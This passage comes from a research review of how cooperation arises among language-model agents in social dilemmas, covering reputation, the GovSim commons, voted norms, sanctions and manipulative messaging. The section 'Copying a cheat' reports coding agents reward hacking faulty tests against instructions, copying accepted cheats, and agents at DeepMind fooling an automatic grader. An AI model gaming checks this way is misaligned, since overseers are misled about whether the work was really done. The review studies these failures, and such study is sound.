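| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The studies' results most likely differ because RepuNet's agents could choose their partners. Cooperators formed clusters and cut their links to defectors, so agents with bad reputations had fewer partners. CoopEval assigned partners at random, and an agent could punish a defector only by defecting too, which damaged its own record. But the studies also used different models and instructions, and neither tested partner choice separately.

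RepuNet's results come from a fixed group of 20 agents, none of which could return under a new name. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, which suggests that a network like this, relying on praise, would be an easy target for a Sybil attack. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, by Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, describes how one participant in such an attack creates many fake identities, called Sybils, that report invented transactions with one another to improve their scores.

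### Fishing with a voted norm

The fishing lake in the experiments by Rehm and by Faulkner and colleagues comes from GovSim, the Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Each month, agents privately decide how many fish to take and then talk. After that, the remaining fish double, as in Rehm's version. The run ends after 12 months, or sooner if the stock collapses. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) notes that GovSim also has versions about a shared pasture and about pollution, and that all its agents have equal rights.

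Suppose five agents share a lake that holds 100 fish. If each takes 10 in the first month, the remaining 50 double and the lake is full again. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, and the same catch in the second month would empty the lake.

In 2024, even the best model sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. Agents that could not talk overused it by 22%. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did extended survival by four months. Those models are now several generations old, so these figures are not a guide to what current models would do.

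Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, used a different simulated fishery to compare two ways for a group to align its behavior. Agents choose how much effort to put into fishing without being told how effort affects their catch or how fast the fish stock recovers. They can learn from peers that have done well, and they can propose a group norm in ordinary language and vote on it. They can also give up some of their own payoff to punish one another. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, when an agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

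To separate the two methods, Gupta and colleagues removed one or both of them in runs with three models:

| Version | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|
| Neither method | 16.2 |
| Learning from successful peers only | 17.6 |
| Voted norm only | 27.1 |
| Both | About 23 |

The last figure is an inference. The paper compares the reduced versions with a mean of 20.98 rounds, which appears, judging by its statistics, to be the average of all four versions. If so, the full system's mean is about 23 rounds.

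The voted norm helped much more than imitation, and adding imitation to it probably made the results worse. Copying successful agents works badly in a fishery because an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock collapses. The voted norm worked especially well in groups that started out selfish, which survived 38.2 rounds on average.

The benefit depended on the model, though. With only the voted norm, groups run by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B survived for 32.3 rounds on average, while those run by GPT-4o survived for 16.7. The software also left enforcement to the agents, who judged whether a peer had broken the norm and bore the expense of any punishment. The experiment therefore tests an agreed rule backed by peer punishment rather than an institution with its own enforcer.

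### Choosing a group that can punish

Agents can also choose whether to face punishment, as the students in Vienna did. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave seven copies of a language model 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent chose a group with or without sanctions and received 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each group's contributions grew by 60% and were shared equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

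An agent counts as a free-rider in the table if it contributed five tokens or fewer. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with a similar design.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riders | Punishments per reward | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | Near 0% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Not reported |
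| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, free-rode more than older models. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing was the best strategy where nobody could punish it. The older models almost all joined the group with sanctions, but unlike people, they gave many rewards and hardly any punishments.

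Reasoning may not explain the difference. In CoopEval, newer models defected when the game had no mechanism, whether or not they reasoned at length. But CoopEval's prompts told the models to maximize their own points, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their agents no goal. The two studies also used different generations of models, so together they do not show whether training, reasoning or the instruction caused the free-riding.

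Contributions alone don't show how much the agents lost through punishment. If nobody contributes or punishes, each agent ends the round with 40 tokens, and if everyone contributes fully, each has 52. At Llama's average contribution, each agent should have ended with about 51, but the average was only 46.8. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, so the missing tokens must have gone on punishment. This is why GPT-4o earned more than Llama despite contributing less. The agents run by o3-mini on its high setting contributed more than twice as much as those run by o1-mini, but ended with less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. That result comes from a single run, but it shows that a group can lose more through punishment than it gains from contributing.

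### Copying a cheat

When agents copy whoever does best, the behavior that spreads depends on how success is measured. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which correct code failed one faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

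When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read their teammates' code in a record that labeled anything that passed the tests as accepted. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Those teams produced their own records, so the records with cheats may have differed in other ways. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single accepted cheat was enough to raise the share of GPT-5.6 Luna agents that cheated from 44% to 96%. The share rose from 9% to 86% among GPT-4.1 agents, while GPT-5.6 Terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

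Imitation was only part of the cause, because the automatic check had also approved the cheats. Among single agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this.

Correcting the verdict afterwards only partly reduced copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw them still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test, so an institution that publishes every violation may also teach agents how to cheat.

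Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came before the institution had approved anything. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one the institution had accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbors without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later, but reached only 12% if honest agents posted warnings. When the agents moved to a second problem, they all followed the rule. Cheating could last longer if agents had seen a cheat officially accepted. In a separate experiment, agents moved to a new problem with a blank record. Of those that had seen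 an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with a blank record.

A similar case occurred at Google DeepMind, where 100 research agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), they had correctly solved 37 when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get fake solutions to the other 34 accepted. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 14% of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and about a quarter blew the whistle. The whistleblowers tried to defend the norm by auditing fake proofs, warning their peers and filing complaints, but tbreak reports that they could not stop the exploit because they had no enforcement tools.

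### The mechanisms side by side

The table combines these results with the earlier experiments on people and software. "Theory" marks entries that rest on models or reasoning alone.

| Mechanism | Information needed | Who bears the cost | Newcomers and large populations | Speed of change | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated play | The partner's past moves | Both partners, when they retaliate | Weak if agents rarely meet again (theory) | Next round | Lasting retaliation after one betrayal |
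| Reputation | The partner's conduct toward others | Whoever keeps and shares the records (theory) | Newcomers have no record, and large groups need many records (theory) | A few encounters | Agents misread records; fake identities distort them (theory) |
| Peer punishment | Who broke the norm | The punisher and the target | Each agent can watch only a few others (theory) | Next round | Agents leave it to others, or punish so much that the group loses |
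| Imitation | What others did and how it turned out | Nobody directly | Newcomers copy what they see; cheating spread through networks of 256 | Minutes or a few rounds | Cheats and short-term gains spread |
| Voted norm with peer punishment | Members' proposals and recent conduct | Voters and punishers | Large groups may need different local rules (theory) | One vote | Some models gain little from it |
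| Sanctions by an institution | Records of everyone's conduct | Members or the operator | Rules cover newcomers at once (theory) | When the rule changes (theory) | Penalties target the wrong pattern |
| Mediators and contracts | Moves that software can verify | The parties, plus whoever runs the software (theory) | Newcomers must agree first (theory); tested with up to three players | As soon as the players agree | Gains are unequal, and weaker models often fail to delegate |
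| Blocking by software | Whether an act is valid | The operator | Rules cover newcomers at once (theory) | When the operator loads new rules | Valid acts can still do harm |

The entry on lasting retaliation comes from earlier experiments that Ren and colleagues cite, in which language models often defected permanently after a single betrayal.

Most of the entries on newcomers rest on theory. A system is open if unfamiliar agents can join partway through and defectors can return under new names, but none of the experiments that compared mechanisms allowed either. Institutions should have an advantage over reciprocity and reputation in open systems because they can apply a rule to an agent with no history, but nobody has yet measured that advantage by comparing them in the same game.

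### When more cooperation is worse

A cooperation rate measures how often agents make the choice the experimenter labeled cooperative. It does not measure what they or anyone else gained. If the agents are firms keeping prices high, for example, a higher rate is worse for their customers.

GovSim's standard measures are broader. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists them as survival time, survival rate, total gain, inequality and over-usage. A score based on survival alone can reward too much restraint. If a lake can sustain a catch of 50 fish a month and the agents take 20, the stock survives but the agents forgo 60% of the possible catch. Gupta and colleagues therefore also measure efficiency, the actual catch divided by the highest sustainable one. In their richer lake, some groups that started out altruistic fished so little that members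 starved.

Averages can also hide who survives. In Rehm's severely declining lake, extra reasoning and extra money prevented starvation equally well. But across all runs, an average of 1.40 of the five original agents remained at the end with extra money, compared with 0.82 with extra reasoning. Inequality was also lower with extra money, at 9.3 compared with 17.4 on a Gini scale from 0 (everyone has the same) to 100.

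Cooperation can also come from manipulation. In *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance*, de Curtò and de Zarzà (2026) simulated a network of 80 agents and used Llama-3.3-70B to devise messages to make them cooperate. They also added candidate messages designed to break the rules, to test the safeguards. One version of the system chose whatever raised cooperation most, often intense, fear-based messages aimed at the best-connected agents. Another filtered out fear, exaggeration and misleading claims. The full version also weighed the risk of manipulation and limited the agents' exposure to messages.

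They scored each version by multiplying cooperation by three other measures, so that a low value on any of them lowers the total:

| | No constraints | Filter only | Full governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.873 | 0.802 | 0.770 |
| Autonomy | 0.867 | 0.960 | 0.985 |
| Integrity of information | 0.959 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Fairness | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Product | 0.645 | 0.733 | 0.741 |

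The system without constraints produced the most cooperation and the lowest overall score. This is a useful illustration, but it is not evidence of how real agents respond to fear. The 80 agents followed formulas and were not language models. As an agent's exposure to messages rises, one formula raises its chance of cooperating and another lowers its autonomy, so the trade-off between cooperation and autonomy was built into the simulation.

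The difference between the filter and full governance is small compared with the variation over time. The ranking also depends on what goes into the score. Without autonomy in the product, the filter scores 0.764, full governance 0.752 and no constraints 0.743. If fairness is left out as well, the system without constraints scores highest. Someone has to decide which components matter before an experiment can show which mechanism is best.
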